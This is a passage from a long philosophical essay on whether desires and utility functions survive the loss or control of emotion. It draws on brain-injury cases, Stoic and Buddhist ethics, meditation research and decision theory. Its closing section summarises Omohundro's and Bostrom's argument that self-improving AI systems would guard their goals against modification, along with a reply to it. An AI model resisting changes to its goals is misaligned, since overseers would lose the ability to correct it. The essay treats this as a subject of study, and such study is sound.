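| Ventromedial prefrontal damage | Weaker responses to emotional material, but bodily reactions to winning and losing | Goals such as money, company and dinner remain | Plenty, but badly chosen or very slow |
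| Akinetic mutism | One patient recalled that nothing had mattered | Little sign of any | Almost none |
| Auto-activation deficit | Flat when alone, but a bodily reaction to money | Unclear | Little without a prompt, near normal with one |
| Major depression | Often low, but aroused emotions still increase effort | Rewards have less effect on effort | Reduced |
| Very low dopamine in rats | Normal signs of liking sweet tastes | Little "wanting" | Little effort to get food |
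| Emotional blunting | Muted, both pleasant and unpleasant | Often kept, sometimes weaker | Usually continues |
| Depersonalisation | Numb, though often distressed by the numbness | Largely kept | Usually continues |
| Pain asymbolia | Pain without distress | Less concern to protect the body | Normal except in response to pain and some threats |

None of these people has lost all emotion, and doctors haven't found anyone who has, because emotion doesn't depend on a single part of the brain that an injury could remove. Damasio's list includes the amygdala, the insula, the cingulate cortex, the basal ganglia, the brain stem and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Some of these also help to keep a person awake, breathing and able to move. An injury that destroyed them all would probably leave the person unconscious or dead, so their lack of desires wouldn't show whether desire requires emotion.

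Very extensive brain damage can leave a person largely intact. A man known as Roger lost much of the amygdala, the insula, the cingulate cortex and the ventromedial region to encephalitis. He had a normal IQ, and his only obvious problems were severe amnesia and the loss of smell and taste. Researchers associate these regions with emotion, but losing so much of them did not make Roger obviously emotionless, so an ordinary stroke or tumor is unlikely to have that effect.

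These patients, apart from any whose illness began very early, acquired most of their goals while they still had ordinary emotions. Even if one of them lost every feeling and went on pursuing those goals, this would show only that a person can keep desires without emotion, not that anyone could acquire them without it.

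## Did Stoics and Buddhists aim to remove desire along with emotion?

No patient has lost every emotion while keeping all other faculties intact. But Stoics and Buddhists have deliberately tried to rid themselves of some emotions for more than two thousand years, and critics have long suspected that anyone who succeeded would stop wanting things. Both traditions denied this and described what would still motivate such a person to act.

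### What the Stoics wanted to lose

Stoicism began in Athens around 300 BC. The Stoics aimed at *apatheia*, or freedom from passion. They didn't admire apathy, although the English word comes from *apatheia*. By a passion they meant a mistaken judgement that something is good or bad, and the excessive impulse that comes with it.

The theory depends on an unusual view of value, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in its entry on Stoicism. The Stoics thought that virtue is the only good and vice the only evil. Everything else, including health, wealth and life itself, is "indifferent". They argued that something good must always benefit its owner, just as something hot must always give heat, and that wealth doesn't always benefit its owner. Rival schools replied that a virtuous man who was poor, despised and dying in pain could hardly be completely happy, but the Stoics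 insisted that he could.

Suppose a merchant hears that his ship may have sunk. He judges that something bad is about to happen to him, and he is afraid. *The objects of Stoic εὐπάθειαι* (Reed, 2017) explains that the Stoics thought the soul consists of reason alone, so only a judgement of value can move anyone to act. In their view, the merchant's fear is a false judgement, because losing a cargo can't make his life worse. The fear is also hard to stop. Chrysippus, the third head of the school, compared passion to running, because a runner can't stop at will the way a walker can.

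A Stoic therefore wouldn't try to lose an emotion but keep the desire behind it. The Stoics counted appetite, which translators often call "desire", as one of the four basic passions. If the merchant came to believe that money isn't good, he would lose both his fear of poverty and his appetite for riches.

### What the sage keeps

In place of passions, the Stoics' ideal person, the sage, has "good feelings" (*eupatheiai*), which rest on true judgements and never become excessive.

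| Judgement about | Passion | Good feeling |
|---|---|---|
| A present good | Pleasure | Joy |
| A future good | Appetite | Wishing |
| A future evil | Fear | Caution |
| A present evil | Distress | None |

Wishing (*boulesis*) is a rational form of desire. No good feeling corresponds to distress, and Reed uses this gap to argue that good feelings are responses only to the sage's own virtue and vice. Sages fall ill and lose money, so if good feelings were responses to such things, a sage who was ill should have an unpleasant one, and the Stoics would have listed it. On Reed's reading nothing is missing, because a sage has no vice to regret. Some scholars disagree and think that the good feelings concern things like health.

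If Reed is right, the sage wishes only for virtue, so wishing can't explain why she takes medicine. Reed accepts Tad Brennan's answer that the Stoic texts describe another kind of impulse, which he calls "selection". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Stoics regarded health, wealth and education as "preferred", though not good, and sickness, poverty and ignorance as "dispreferred". A sage selects the medicine because health is preferred and taking the medicine is appropriate in her situation. She is disposed to get the medicine, so on the usual account of desire she wants it.

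Cicero reports a Stoic comparison with an archer, who does everything he can to hit the target but whose real aim is to shoot well. A merchant who thought like this would hire a good captain and have the hull inspected, but stay calm if the ship sank. He would still prefer a safe arrival to a wreck but would have lost his fear, which nearly fits the separation claim. But some of his other preferences would have changed. He might once have lied to save a valuable cargo, and now he wouldn't lie for any sum.

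The later Stoic Epictetus quotes Chrysippus as saying that he would keep choosing health as long as he didn't know what was going to happen, but that if he knew he was fated to be ill, he would want to be ill. His preference for health seems to have rested on a guess about what nature had planned for him. Most people who want to be calmer about illness still want to prefer health, even when they know they will be ill.

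### Grief for a friend

In the first century AD, Seneca, in *On Self-Control*, promised his friend Lucilius that Stoicism wouldn't take away anything he was unwilling to lose. Seneca would forbid desires but still let people wish for the same things, which they would pursue with less fear and enjoy more. He then imagined Lucilius objecting that it is natural to suffer when a friend dies and that some tears should be allowed.

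Seneca replies that nobody can be sure of stopping at "some", because every emotion starts weak and grows stronger. He thinks it is therefore easier to keep an emotion out than to get rid of it. He adds that a sage can halt his tears at will, but that ordinary people should not take the risk. In support, he cites the earlier Stoic Panaetius. When a young man asked Panaetius whether a wise man should fall in love, he answered that they could discuss the wise man later, but that the two of them had better not try it.

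This psychological claim is doubtful, because most bereaved people grieve for a time and then recover without any philosophical training. Seneca also misses part of the objection, which is that a friend's death might deserve grief even if grief is hard to control.

Reed raises a more serious difficulty. Philosophers have often complained that a sage would not be distressed when the people she loves are in pain. The Stoics could reply that pain isn't really bad. But they did think vice was bad, and on Reed's interpretation a sage would feel no distress even if a friend became cruel or dishonest. The Stoics also taught that people should bring all of humanity into their innermost circle of concern. Reed doubts that a sage could do this if she didn't mind what happened to anyone, and he leaves the puzzle unsolved.

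Becker, a modern defender of the Stoics, replies in *Stoic Emotion* that the image of a sage with almost no feelings comes from careless use of the ancient texts, since the Stoics insisted that some emotions are good. They counted goodwill and affection as forms of wishing, so a sage could be fond of her friends and help them. This answers the charge of coldness but not the charge about grief, because their list of good emotions has none that corresponds to distress. A Stoic mother would pull her child out of a fire, but it is harder to say whether she would care about the child, because on Helm's view caring includes being upset when things go wrong.

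We can't check any of this by examining a sage, since the Stoics admitted that they weren't sages themselves and apparently never met one.

### Craving and the wish to act

Buddhism seems to require more than Stoicism. Its second noble truth is that suffering comes from craving, and the third is that suffering ends when craving does. One LessWrong commenter thought this was horrible if "craving" meant desire, but was interested if it meant something else.

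*Tanha*, the word translated as "craving", literally means "thirst". The early texts list three kinds: craving for sensual pleasure, for existence and for non-existence. The last can include wanting to be rid of an unpleasant experience, so someone who can't stand being angry may crave an end to his anger. Another word, *chanda*, can mean the wish to do something, and Buddhist teachers don't ask their students to give up every such wish. In the standard description of right effort, which is part of the path to enlightenment, a monk has to arouse *chanda* to abandon bad states of mind and develop good ones.

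A craving and a wish are easiest to tell apart when something gets in the way. If Nora craves tea and the tin is empty, she finds this intolerable and feels that she can't be content until she has a cup. If she only wishes to make some, she may walk to the shop just as quickly, but she can accept it if the shop is shut.

The early Buddhist texts also use chanda for sensual desire, which is an obstacle to meditation, and later scholars drew the contrast between chanda and tanha (craving) more sharply than those texts did. So we can't settle whether Buddhists aimed to remove desire by saying that they reject tanha and approve of chanda. The answer depends on whether someone without craving would still want to do anything.

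In one early Buddhist text, a brahmin named Unnabha tells Ananda, the Buddha's attendant, that nobody could use desire to get rid of desire, because the task would never end. Ananda asks whether Unnabha had wanted to come to the park where they are talking, and whether that desire ended when he arrived. Unnabha agrees that it did. Ananda replies that a monk's desire for enlightenment ends in the same way when he is enlightened. This is a good answer to the charge that the project defeats itself, but it explains only how that one desire ends, not what the monk will want afterward.

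The story of the Buddha's enlightenment is more relevant, but it doesn't entirely remove the worry. According to the early texts, he was inclined to do nothing afterwards, because he thought teaching would be tiresome and nobody would understand him. A god pleaded with him, he looked at the world with compassion, and he then taught for about 45 years. Whether or not any of this happened, early Buddhists evidently thought that a person without craving could work hard for decades, though he might need persuading first.

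### Would an enlightened person mind a tyrant?

Some Buddhists described enlightenment as realizing that emotions don't need to be caused by things in the world. When a LessWrong commenter asked them about a tyrant torturing his people, they answered that "Buddhism isn't a save-the-world religion". In the comments on *Meditation, insight, and rationality. (Part 1 of 3)*, a reader replied more helpfully that in Zen, it might be right to overthrow the tyrant, but not to spend a lot of time being upset that tyranny exists.

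The first commenter feared losing a preference, and compared this to Gandhi taking a pill that would make him want to kill. Someone replied that it was more like Gandhi no longer whipping himself every time another person committed a murder, which would leave him just as opposed to murder.

The reply is right that two people can feel the same and still rank outcomes differently. The commenter unintentionally gave a good example. He enjoyed working on treatments for diseases, but he would gladly have paid $50 for a ready-made cure for Alzheimer's, even though that would have ended the work. He wanted patients to recover, and a desire like that could in principle persist even if his feelings about them changed.

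The desire to help might not outlast sympathy in practice, if one commenter was right that he would never think of helping without a pang of sympathy. His opponent answered that different feelings lead to different actions. In his experience, people who feel bad about poverty in Africa hold protests, while the philanthropists he knew felt good about being able to help and went there to do it. He thought outrage was useful in emergencies but poor at sustaining work that takes years. Another reader disagreed. Finding something unacceptable had helped her get a stranger's car out of a market space she had rented, and she pointed out that many people found slavery unacceptable during the century it took Britain to abolish it. This evidence is all anecdotal, but the example of slavery makes it hard to believe that outrage never sustains long campaigns.

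The two sides disagreed less than they had thought. One of the defenders of Zen said that Zen allows a momentary twinge, as long as it doesn't interfere with anything practical. The Stoics made a similar allowance. Aulus Gellius, a Roman writer, was once in a storm at sea with a Stoic philosopher, who turned pale. When Gellius later asked why, the philosopher showed him a book in which Epictetus explained that even a wise man may turn pale at a sudden danger, provided he doesn't judge that something terrible is happening. If the enlightened person still feels a brief pang on hearing about the tyrant, he keeps what the commenter most wanted to protect. The commenter was satisfied with this.

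### What meditators report

Religious texts can only show what their practices were supposed to do. There is some evidence of the practices' actual effects, but little of it concerns people who claim to have ended craving.

In experiments that Andrew Hafenbrack and Kathleen Vohs published in 2018, people who had just done a short mindfulness exercise were less motivated to do mundane tasks than people who hadn't, but did them about equally well. The researchers attributed the lower motivation to people becoming calmer and less concerned with the future. This suggests that people can feel less motivated to work without doing worse work. But a few minutes of meditation is very different from years of it, and DavidM, who wrote the post about meditation, thought that simply relaxing and following the breath rarely leads to enlightenment.

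Some long-term meditators lose motivation. Jared Lindahl, Willoughby Britton and colleagues interviewed about 60 Western Buddhists for a study published in 2017. Some said they had lost emotion, and some said they had lost interest in things they used to enjoy or that their goals had changed. The researchers looked for people who had run into difficulties, so the study shows that these changes happen but not how often.

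People who discuss meditation online also tell of a man who reached stream entry, the first stage of enlightenment in Buddhism, and then did little for several years. He didn't feel particularly bad about it, which may be the most alarming part of the story for someone who hopes to keep her goals. Eventually he found new things he wanted to do, and he is now busy again.

One explanation is that he had been relying on craving or guilt to motivate himself and had nothing ready to replace them. A writer on meditation describes a similar experience that didn't involve enlightenment. For years he did most things to escape anxiety, and when he got rid of its source, he no longer knew what to do with his time. In a case like his, many of the lost desires were instrumental, so he no longer needed them. But someone might also rely on anxiety to pursue something she wants for its own sake, such as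 finishing a novel, and without the anxiety she might never finish it.

Jeffery Martin interviewed about 50 people who said they had reached a lasting state of this kind. Most had changed very little outwardly and kept their hobbies, political views, and tastes in food and clothes. Those who had gone furthest said they no longer had any emotions. If this were true, it would be the best evidence that a person's preferences can survive without emotion.

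That claim is doubtful. One of the men Martin interviewed had lost his father and his sister within a week. Over dinner he said he felt deeply peaceful. Meanwhile, a colleague of Martin's asked the man's partner the same questions, and the partner said he was sleeping badly, had lost his appetite and was tense. He may have lost much of his awareness of his emotions rather than the emotions themselves, in which case they could still have been supporting his preferences.

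The samples are also a problem, because people who are happy with the results of meditation are probably more willing to talk about them, and someone who has lost interest in everything may not reply to a researcher. DavidM was impressed that serious meditators describe the same changes in the same order, but one of his readers pointed out that this proves nothing if we decide who is enlightened by whether they give the right description. Meditators also learn from their teachers what to expect.

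Brain scans depend less on what people say, but so far researchers have mostly used them to study other questions. In 2023, for example, Winson Yang, Matthew Sacchet and colleagues reported on repeated scans of one experienced meditator in deep absorption. Such scans can show what his brain does while he meditates, but not whether he wants to see his friends afterwards. To find that out, researchers would have to follow people from before they began to meditate, record their choices over several years, and interview both them and their families.

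## Is changing a desire the same as changing a utility function?

Suppose researchers followed a meditator for several years and found that she turned down a promotion she would once have eagerly accepted. She may have stopped caring about money, or she may have heard that the new manager was a bully, or come to enjoy her present job too much to want to leave. In each case she no longer wants the promotion, so the LessWrong commenter who thought that changing a desire in effect changes one's utility function would presumably say that her utility function has changed.

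That can't be right in the bully case. She may still want the same things from a job and have learned that the promotion won't provide them. The other cases are harder, partly because people disagree about what a utility function describes.

### Does utility describe choices or states of mind?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem starts from an agent's preferences and leaves open what a preference is. On the behavioral reading, Nora's preference for tea over coffee is a pattern in what she chooses, and her utility function summarizes such patterns. On the mental reading, the preference is a state of mind that helps cause her choices, and the utility function describes that state.

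The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended the behavioral reading in 2008 under the name "mindless economics". They held that economists should test their theories only against people's choices, and that two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory. On this view, a meditator who makes the same choices as before has the same utility function, and there is no further question about what she wants.

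Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, answer that the evidence for a theory often differs from what the theory is about. Archaeologists, for example, use broken pots as evidence for theories about how people lived. They also see no reason to restrict the evidence to choices, since scientists in other fields keep finding new ways to observe things. Their main argument is that scientists normally accept that something exists if their best theories need it, as physicists do with electrons. The best theories of economic choice all include something that functions as a preference, so they conclude that economists should accept, at least for now, that preferences are real states of mind.

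This argument supports preferences better than it supports exact utilities. Many people violate the independence axiom, so a theory that gives each of them a precise utility function describes their minds only roughly. Dietrich and List accept that theories of choice simplify the mind, as a physicist's model simplifies a planet. But the rougher the description, the less sense it makes to ask whether a small change in desire has changed the utility function.

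The philosopher Daniel Hausman also favors the mental reading. He thinks a preference is a comparison of two alternatives that takes in everything the person considers relevant. *Rationality Preferences and Utility Theory* explains that, on this reading, preferences combine with beliefs to cause choices. Francesco Guala's example shows why the beliefs matter. Vincent eats at Pizza Bella Napoli because he prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio. Tony prefers Vesuvio but wrongly believes it is closed, so he eats at Bella Napoli too. The two men make the same choice despite having opposite preferences. Defenders of the behavioral reading, such as Johanna Thoma, can reply that the men chose from different options, since Tony thought he had only one. The reply works, but it relies on Tony's belief, which is a mental state.

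*What Preferences Really Are* (2022) rejects Hausman's definition and argues that economists don't need an explicit definition of preference. That may be true of an economist predicting tea sales, but it is less helpful to someone wondering whether she will still want the same things when she is calmer.

A state can be mental without being felt. Dietrich and List identify preferences by their role in motivating action and leave aside how they feel. So Phenumb, who pursues his goals without pleasure or disappointment, could have a utility function on either reading.

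### Are desires or preferences more basic?

Utilities represent preferences, so the commenter's claim also depends on how preferences relate to desires. Most economists and decision theorists take preference to be the basic attitude and explain desire in terms of it. *Preference as Desire* defends the opposite view, that people want things to different degrees and a preference is a comparison between two of those degrees.

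The two views disagree about what happens if all of someone's desires weaken together. The musician from the earlier example gives the orchestra a utility of 1, her present job 0.6 and unemployment 0. Suppose she becomes half as keen on everything. Her utilities might then be 0.5, 0.3 and 0, but this only changes the scale, so the same utility function still describes her. If desires are basic, she has changed a lot even though her utility function hasn't. If preferences are basic, it is hard to say what "half as keen on everything" could mean, because a desire is strong or weak only compared with her other desires.

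The same would be true if her desires faded to a thousandth of their former strength. Her utility function would change only if they vanished, because she would then be indifferent between all three outcomes. So in principle, someone could go most of the way to standby mode without changing her utility function. In practice, her dislike of effort might not fade as fast as her other desires. She would then stop doing things that took effort, because her preferences would have changed.

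The philosopher John Pollock argued that preferences aren't basic, because a mind couldn't store them all. Even if situations differed in only 20 features, each either present or absent, there would be over a million possible situations and about 550 billion pairs to compare. It would be much easier to store how much one likes each feature and work out a preference when a choice comes up.

Schulz (2015), in *Preferences vs. Desires*, thinks neither efficiency nor the structure of decision theory settles the dispute. A mind with basic preferences could also store only a few general ones, such as a preference for more pay over less, and work out the rest. Schulz leans towards preferences because they make it easier to explain some of the patterns researchers find in people's decisions. Intransitive choices are a plausible example. If every option had its own degree of desire, comparing the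 degrees would always put the options in a consistent order, just as comparing people's heights does.

### Wants that don't fit a utility function

Suppose three orchestras offer the musician a place. Orchestra A pays £40,000, B pays £38,000 and C pays £36,000, but B plays better than A, and C plays better than B. When the difference in pay is less than £3,000, she ignores it and prefers the orchestra that plays better, so she prefers B to A and C to B. The difference between A and C is £4,000, which is too much to ignore, so she prefers A to C.

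No utility function can represent these preferences, because B's number would have to be higher than A's, C's higher than B's, and A's higher than C's. If she later stopped caring about pay, she would rank C first, B second and A last. This change of desire would give her a utility function over the three orchestras, which she didn't have before.

She may also have gaps in her preferences, which no single utility function can represent. Suppose she can't decide between a career in music and one in medicine. If she were indifferent, an extra £500 a year for musicians would make her prefer music, but very likely she would still be unable to decide. It would then be wrong to give the two careers the same utility, or to give either a higher one. Some theorists represent such a person with a set of utility functions, and say that she prefers one thing to another only when every function in the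 set ranks it higher. If she came to care more about music, the set might lose the functions that rank medicine first. Her change in desire would then change the set, rather than a single utility function.

A person with conflicting desires can still have a utility function. The musician wants both the security of her job and the excitement of the orchestra, and the figure of 0.6 shows how she weighs one against the other. The conflict would prevent her from having a utility function only if she couldn't settle it, or settled it differently from day to day for no reason. Many people have such unsettled conflicts about the larger questions in their lives. Hausman regards complete and transitive preferences as an idealization that is most accurate when someone chooses from a short list, as when buying a car. So it is safer to speak of someone's utility function over a particular range of outcomes.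 The musician's covers only the orchestra, her job, unemployment and gambles between them.

### Four changes in the musician's life

The orchestra announces an audition. To take part, she must resign from her job, so she will be unemployed if she fails. She believes she has a 0.7 chance of success. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.7, which is more than the 0.6 she gives her job, so she wants to audition. She then learns that there are far more applicants than she thought and that her chance is only 0.5, so she no longer wants to audition. Her utilities are still 1, 0.6 and 0, and she would have refused a 0.5 chance last week too. Her desire to audition was instrumental, and she lost it because her belief about her chances changed. The meditator who heard about the bully lost her desire for the promotion in the same way.

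Suppose instead that her chance really is 0.7, but she has grown fonder of her job. Its utility has risen to 0.8, so she refuses the audition. She still ranks the three outcomes in the same order, but the gap in utility between her job and the orchestra has shrunk from two thirds to a quarter of the gap between unemployment and her job. Her utility function has therefore changed, as the commenter would expect.

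The numbers don't show which of her desires changed, though. If she had cooled towards the orchestra and felt the same about her job, we might write 0.75, 0.6 and 0. If she had come to dread unemployment, we might write 1, 0.6 and −1. Both sets of numbers represent the same preferences as 1, 0.8 and 0. Or she might want all three outcomes as much as before but have become warier of gambling. On the behavioral reading, these are four descriptions of one change, but on the mental reading they are different changes. Other evidence could then tell them apart, such as whether she now stays late to talk to her colleagues or lies awake worrying about the rent.

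Suppose the musician has severe stage fright, and that when she gave the orchestra a utility of 1 she was thinking of playing there in terror. She values playing there calmly at 1.5, which means she thinks a two-thirds chance of playing calmly, with unemployment otherwise, is as good as playing in terror for certain. Treatment then cures her stage fright. An audition with only a 0.5 chance of success now has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, up from 0.5, so she wants to audition where she would once have refused. The treatment changed what playing in the orchestra would be like for her, but it didn't change her utilities. Even before it, she would have given up her job for a 0.5 chance of playing there calmly.

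The commenter hoped that controlling emotions would do this. A different treatment might have left her just as frightened but no longer bothered by the fear. The utility of playing in terror would then rise from 1 towards 1.5, so her utility function would have changed. The two treatments might look alike from the outside, since she goes to the audition after either one.

In the last case, her chance of success is 0.7, she assigns her job a utility of 0.6, and she wants to audition, but every evening she puts off sending in the form until tomorrow, and she misses the deadline. On the behavioral reading, she must have preferred to do something else each evening. That makes it hard to explain why she is furious with herself, or why she asked a friend earlier in the month to take her television away. On the mental reading, she ranked the audition above her job throughout and failed to act on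 that ranking. If she overcomes the habit of putting things off, she will behave very differently without changing any of her utilities.

The mental reading seems to describe her better, but if any choice can count as a lapse, we can credit her with almost any preferences, whatever she does. To avoid this, we need evidence that a particular choice was a lapse, such as her regret afterwards or what she chooses when nothing tempts her.

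### Can every change of taste be a change of circumstances?

We explained the effect of the stage fright treatment by splitting one outcome into two. Some economists use this method far more widely. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, proposing that tastes hardly change and differ little between people.

Stigler and Becker distinguish the things people buy from the things they ultimately want. A music lover buys recordings because she wants to appreciate music, and she produces this appreciation from the recordings, her time and her skill as a listener. Listening makes her more skilled. Suppose a unit of appreciation takes a beginner an hour of Mozart and an experienced listener half an hour. Once she is experienced, she may decide to have three units where she used to have one, which raises her listening from an hour to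 an hour and a half. In Stigler and Becker's account, she listens more because each unit takes less time, and her taste for appreciation is unchanged, even though she seems to have acquired a taste for Mozart.

Heroin has the opposite effect. The user wants euphoria, and each dose makes euphoria harder to produce later. If one dose used to give him ten units of euphoria and now gives him five, he needs 1.6 doses to get eight units. He then takes more heroin than before and gets less euphoria, though his tastes haven't changed. Stigler and Becker treat advertising and fashion similarly. An advertisement persuades people, rightly or wrongly, that a product will give them more of something they already want, such as prestige. A new fashion gives people a new way to get social distinction, which they already wanted.

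They could say the same about the musician's growing fondness for her job. Perhaps she has made friends at work. A job with friends is a different outcome from a job without them, and she may always have been willing to give it a utility of 0.8. If so, making friends affected her much as the cure for stage fright did, and her utility function hasn't changed.

Critics object that nothing could count against this theory. Whenever someone's choices change, an economist can suppose that the person has acquired a skill or that some hidden price has moved. Stigler and Becker admit that their thesis can't be proved directly. They even call it trivial in one sense, because it only urges economists to apply their usual methods as widely as possible. But they think the alternative is worse, because an economist who is free to say that tastes have changed can also explain anything, and has less reason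 to keep looking for a cause. Economists can't avoid the problem by leaving tastes out, either. Rosenberg (2009), in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics*, regards tastes as intractable but indispensable, because tastes and expectations together determine what people choose.

Stigler and Becker's particular explanations are easier to test than their general thesis. They predict, for example, that a tax on a harmfully addictive drug will do little to reduce addicts' use, and that older people will respond less than the young to a lasting change in their surroundings because they have fewer years in which to benefit from new skills. If one of these predictions failed, however, an economist could give up the explanation behind it and still insist that tastes are stable. Some cases also fit the theory badly. For example, an addict may crave heroin on the street where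 he used to buy it, even though he hasn't acquired a new skill and the price of euphoria hasn't fallen.

More detailed descriptions can even make sense of choices that look inconsistent. Dietrich and List discuss the economist Amartya Sen's example of a dinner guest who would take the largest apple if he were at home. Offered a large, a medium and a small apple, he politely takes the medium one. When the large apple has gone, he takes the small one. No ranking of the apples by size fits both choices, because he first picks medium over small and then small over medium. But if taking the largest apple on offer is a different outcome from taking the same apple when a larger one is available, his choices are consistent.

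We could make the musician's circular preferences between the three orchestras fit a utility function in the same way, by treating "C instead of A" as a different outcome from "C instead of B". If we did this without limit, everyone would have a utility function whatever they chose, and nobody's would ever change. A sensible limit is to distinguish two outcomes only when the person cares about the difference. The guest cares about being polite, whereas the musician probably doesn't care which orchestra she turned down. We can't learn what they care about from their choices alone, which is another reason to prefer the mental reading.

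When someone's choices change over time, we should say that the outcomes have changed and the utilities haven't only if her earlier self would have agreed with her later self about the newly described outcomes. Suppose the musician would have given a job with friends a utility of 0.8 even before she made any. Then her utility function is the same. But if she used to place no value on her colleagues' company and now values it highly, her utility function has changed. Gandhi's utility function also changes when he takes the pill that makes him want to kill, however we describe the outcomes, because he ranks "killing people and enjoying it" near the bottom before he takes it and near the top afterwards.

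### Models of preference change

In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, Richard Bradley compares three accounts of how preferences change. These accounts build on Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which gives numbers that Jeffrey called desirabilities to actions as well as to final outcomes. We calculate an action's desirability the same way as a gamble's expected utility.

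When the musician learned about the other applicants, the desirability of auditioning fell from 0.7 to 0.5. So in Jeffrey's theory, losing even an instrumental desire changes one of her desirabilities. The commenter could cite this as some support, but the change comes entirely from the musician's beliefs, and the desirabilities of the orchestra and of unemployment stay the same.

In Bradley's first model, a person's preferences change only when she learns something for certain, and her basic desires stay fixed. The second model allows for less definite information. The musician might hear a rumor about the other applicants and become more doubtful of her chances without being sure of anything. In the third model, her basic desires can change too, as they do if the value she places on her job rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and no new information or circumstance explains it.

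Franz Dietrich and Christian List proposed another model in 2013. Each option has many properties, but only some of them motivate a person at a given time. She has a fixed ranking of combinations of properties, and she prefers the option with the higher-ranked combination of those that currently motivate her. Suppose the orchestra would bring the musician fame and constant travel, and her present job brings neither. At first, only fame motivates her, so she prefers the orchestra. Then she has a child, and travel begins to matter as well. Her preference switches to her present job without any change in her ranking, because she has always ranked having neither fame nor travel above having both.

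The model also suits short-lived changes like those that emotions cause. While Nora is angry, the fact that a remark would hurt her flatmate may count in its favor, and an hour later it may not count at all. But like Stigler and Becker's theory, the model can account for any behavior if we choose the motivating properties after seeing what someone does. It is more informative when we have separate evidence about what motivates the person, such as the reasons she gives or what she was thinking about when she chose.

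### Are desires beliefs about what is good?

David Lewis argued in 1988 that decision theory rules out the simplest version of the view that desires are beliefs about what is good. If desires were such beliefs, a change in a basic desire would be less alarming. If the utility of the musician's job rose from 0.6 to 0.8, she would have changed her mind about how good the job was, much as she changed her mind about her chances at the audition, and she could ask whether the evidence supported her new opinion.

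On that version, a rational person wants something exactly as much as she believes it to be good. If she is 50 percent sure that joining the orchestra would be good, her desire to join has a strength of 0.5. Lewis's argument relies on the fact that Jeffrey's desirability of joining the orchestra is an average over the ways she might join, calculated on the assumption that she does. If she then learns that she has joined, and nothing else, its desirability should stay the same.

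Beliefs about what is good needn't stay the same. Suppose the musician has auditioned and is waiting to hear. She thinks it 50 percent likely that she got in, and 50 percent likely that getting in would be good, and she considers the two matters unrelated. There are four possibilities, and she gives each of them a probability of a quarter:

- She got in, and getting in is good.
- She got in, and getting in isn't good.
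- She didn't get in, and getting in would have been good.
- She didn't get in, and getting in wouldn't have been good.

A friend who knows the truth tells her only that the last possibility is false. The other three are now equally likely, and getting in is good in two of them. Her belief that it is good rises to two thirds, and on this view so does her desire. She then learns from a letter only that she got in. This leaves the first two possibilities, and getting in is good in one of them, so her desire should fall to a half. But according to decision theory, learning only that she got in shouldn't change how desirable it was to get in. The view therefore contradicts decision theory, and similar cases arise for almost any starting probabilities.

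Huw Price replied in 1989 that a small amendment removes the contradiction. The strength of her desire to get in should equal her confidence, on the supposition that she gets in, that getting in is good. After the friend has spoken, two possibilities remain in which she got in, and getting in is good in one of them, so the strength of her desire should be a half. It is still a half when the letter arrives. Others have defended different formulations or, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, questioned whether formal decision theory represents the right things for Lewis's purpose. The argument does not apply to Stampe and Oddie's view, because they think a desire is an appearance of goodness, which is not a belief.

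Price's amendment deals with the example, so Lewis's argument probably doesn't rule out the view that desires are beliefs about the good. But the amendment shows only that this view is consistent. It seems possible for the musician to grow fonder of her job without thinking it any better, as people grow fond of ugly furniture. If that happens, no new belief explains the change, and she can't check the change against the evidence.

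### When does the commenter's claim hold?

Changing a person's desire changes her utility function under fairly strict conditions. Her preferences have to be orderly enough, at least over the relevant outcomes, for her to have a utility function. She must want the thing for its own sake, since she can stop wanting something as a means just by learning that it won't work. The desire must also get stronger or weaker relative to her other desires, so that she would now refuse some gamble she would once have accepted, or the reverse. We have to describe the outcomes in the same way before and after the change, and include everything she cares about. We also have to judge her preferences by how she ranks the outcomes, even when she fails to act on that ranking. When all these conditions hold, the commenter's claim follows almost by definition.

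Getting angry may change a person's utility function, just as losing her anger might. Nora usually prefers peace in the flat to making a sharp remark, but for the ten minutes she is angry about the tea, she prefers to make the remark. Distinguishing a calm remark from an angry one doesn't explain the change, because when she is calm she ranks both below peace. If her urge amounts to a preference, her utility function changes when she gets angry and changes back when she calms down, whereas without the anger it would have stayed the same all evening.

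## Would a rational agent choose to change its own utility function?

Nora doesn't choose to get angry about the tea, so she doesn't choose any change her anger makes to her utility function. Suppose a pill let her choose what she will want from tomorrow on. According to a well-known argument, a rational agent would nearly always refuse a pill that changed which things it wants for their own sake. If that is right, the LessWrong commenter who hoped to keep his desires had a good general reason to.

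### Why Gandhi refuses the pill

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all self-improving AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. He wrote about machines, but the argument applies to any agent that plans ahead. It has three premises and a conclusion:

- An agent chooses the action with the best expected results according to the utility function it has when it chooses.
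- Its later actions will serve whatever utility function it has later.
- If its later actions serve a different utility function, the results will probably be worse according to the one it has now.
- So an agent that foresees all this will keep its utility function.

The LessWrong article *Preference stability* illustrates the argument with Gandhi, who doesn't want anyone to be murdered. He refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he expects that he would then murder people and thinks this would be bad. Telling him that he would enjoy the murders doesn't change his mind, because he is trying to prevent murder, not to enjoy himself. Gandhi would also refuse a milder pill, described by the LessWrong user erratio, that only makes murder seem acceptable and leaves his other values alone.

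Gandhi can value his opposition to murder only as a means and still keep it, because it will stop him from killing people next year. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) calls this motive "goal-content integrity" and points out that it covers only final goals, the objects of intrinsic desires. Agents routinely drop instrumental desires when they learn more, as the musician did when she heard how many people had applied to the orchestra.

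The premise that a different utility function will probably lead to worse results is obviously true of Gandhi's pill, which reverses what he wants, but less obvious for small changes. Someone who only wants to save a particular book, and has already locked it in a vault, may lose nothing if she stops caring about it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to study agents whose intrinsic desires are picked at random, and found that rationality still biases their choices towards preserving those desires. This is only a bias, but it suggests that the argument doesn't depend on extreme examples like murder.

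Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, accept that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, but deny that giving one up is irrational. In their view, rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it by the time it fails to achieve it, so it never neglects a goal it still has.

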